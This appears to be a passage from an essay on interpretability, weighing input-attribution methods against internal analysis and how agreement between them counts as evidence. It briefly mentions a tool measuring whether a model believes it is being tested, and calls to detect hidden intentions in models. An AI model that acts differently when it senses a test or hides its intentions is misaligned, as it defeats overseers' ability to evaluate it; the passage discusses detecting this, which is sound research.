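In another experiment, researchers studied activity that predicts a mouse's next movement and occurs in both halves of its brain. When they briefly silenced one half, the activity soon recovered. Separate tests on the left and right would therefore have agreed, suggesting that neither half was essential. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two halves are partly redundant and that one can restore the other. Silencing both halves helped to show this because the possible mechanisms would have produced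 different results.

Changes to a prompt and changes inside a model can also agree without showing what an internal state represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a tool that translates a model's activations into English. Its developers used it to measure whether a model believed it was being tested. The measure moved as expected when they made prompts more realistic, and also when they steered the model's activations towards or away from this awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would have responded in the same way. The agreement supports a causal link but doesn't test whether the state is a belief.

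### Riskier predictions and different baselines

Defenders of the argument can reply that these are objections to easy tests. A successful prediction that would probably have failed if the claim were false can be stronger evidence than two ordinary agreements. Suppose a test succeeds for only half of true claims and 5% of false ones. A single success has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.91. Two independent positives at the earlier rates raise it to 0.88.

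Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas example as a test of this kind. If the model reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should produce "Sacramento", and it did. Few rival explanations predict that word. The check is partly independent of the explanation under test because the answer comes from the original model, even though the feature belongs to the transcoder.

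Combining input edits with feature interventions can test a still more demanding prediction. Suppose someone changes "Dallas" to a city in California and then restores the Texas features. If the explanation is right, the answer should go from Sacramento back to Austin. Neither an occlusion score nor a graph of the Dallas prompt is enough on its own to predict this sequence.

The other reply is to repeat both methods with deliberately different baselines. A shared baseline could produce the overlapping false alarms in the table if it misled both methods for about 18% of false claims and they otherwise erred independently. Running both methods again with that baseline would reproduce the errors. If errors with a second baseline are unrelated to errors with the first, all four results are positive for $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of true claims and $0.2^2 = 4\%$ of false ones. Four positive results would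 then raise the probability that a claim is true from 0.78 to 0.92.

When occlusion and patching share a baseline, their scores are comparable, but a fault in that baseline could explain their agreement. The best remedy is to repeat the comparison with several baselines, using the same one for both methods each time. If the methods still agree, a fault in any one baseline is less likely to be the reason. The same approach works for metrics and prompts.

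Scores computed with different baselines also measure different things, so they needn't match. For example, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" should have about twice the effect of replacing it with "Alice". If patching reproduces that ratio, the agreement is more informative than two large scores. But researchers have to state the expected pattern in advance, because otherwise they can call almost any set of results an agreement.

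Afifi's study gives a modest example of agreement. Its three methods disagreed about the main constraints, but all showed a shift towards the state of the route in networks that had to learn the constraints rather than have the software enforce them. The shift was about 7 to 11 percentage points with two methods and 20 with DeepLIFT. All three rely on gradients, so they could still share an error.

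### How to combine the methods

Barez and colleagues recommend input attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits. It is fast enough to use widely and can show researchers where to look. They consider it insufficient for explaining the model's internal computation and recommend internal analysis for that, despite the computing and researchers' time it takes.

Triage saves work, but it affects how much confidence a later agreement justifies. If researchers examine only the tokens that received high scores, the internal analysis cannot correct a false zero. With independent errors and the rates above, researchers who required a positive result from both methods would find 64% of true claims, compared with 80% using one method alone.

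Wimsatt describes a similar loss in astronomy. Scientists combined repeated pictures of Mars to bring out its fixed features, and the processing removed the moon Deimos as noise because it was never in the same place twice. They recovered it because they already knew it was there. Including a random sample of low-scoring tokens in the internal analysis would give researchers some protection against overlooking tokens that matter despite their low scores.

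Mindful Modeler's newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* argues that input attribution is enough for many users and that internal analysis has fallen short of expectations, especially for people who only use language models. A language model is a classifier that chooses among tokens, so LIME and Shapley values apply to it without access to its internals. Users can group tokens into sentences or paragraphs and score each group.

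The post describes some difficulties with using Shapley values. Calculating them takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model. Explaining six output tokens in terms of eight input tokens produces 48 scores. The probabilities that the calculation normally uses aren't available for some commercial models.

This position is reasonable for questions about the input. Someone who wants to know whether a paragraph in a contract changed a model's summary can edit the paragraph and find out, and a list of attention heads would add little. The complaint about internal analysis is less convincing for developers. Šekrst and Geld describe how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to treat an English speaker as Russian. English descriptions of its activations led the developers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated but the responses had not. Šekrst and Geld criticize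 the tool because it doesn't establish whether such descriptions are true, but the descriptions can still be useful leads.

The case for internal analysis is strongest when the claim is about the mechanism. Hu and colleagues want interventions that distinguish between rival accounts of what a component does. Šekrst and Geld want a check that doesn't depend on the explanation. They accept that such checks take too much work to cover everything a deployed model does.

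Barez and colleagues go further and call for internal analysis to detect hidden intentions, verify that a model lacks a capability, and support safety guarantees beyond the tested inputs. Current methods often can't do these things. According to the survey, an analysis may find one route to a behaviour and miss others, so failing to find a capability inside a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

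The choice is hardest for an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model but has to judge a claim about its mechanism. Collecting more perturbation scores can't settle that claim.
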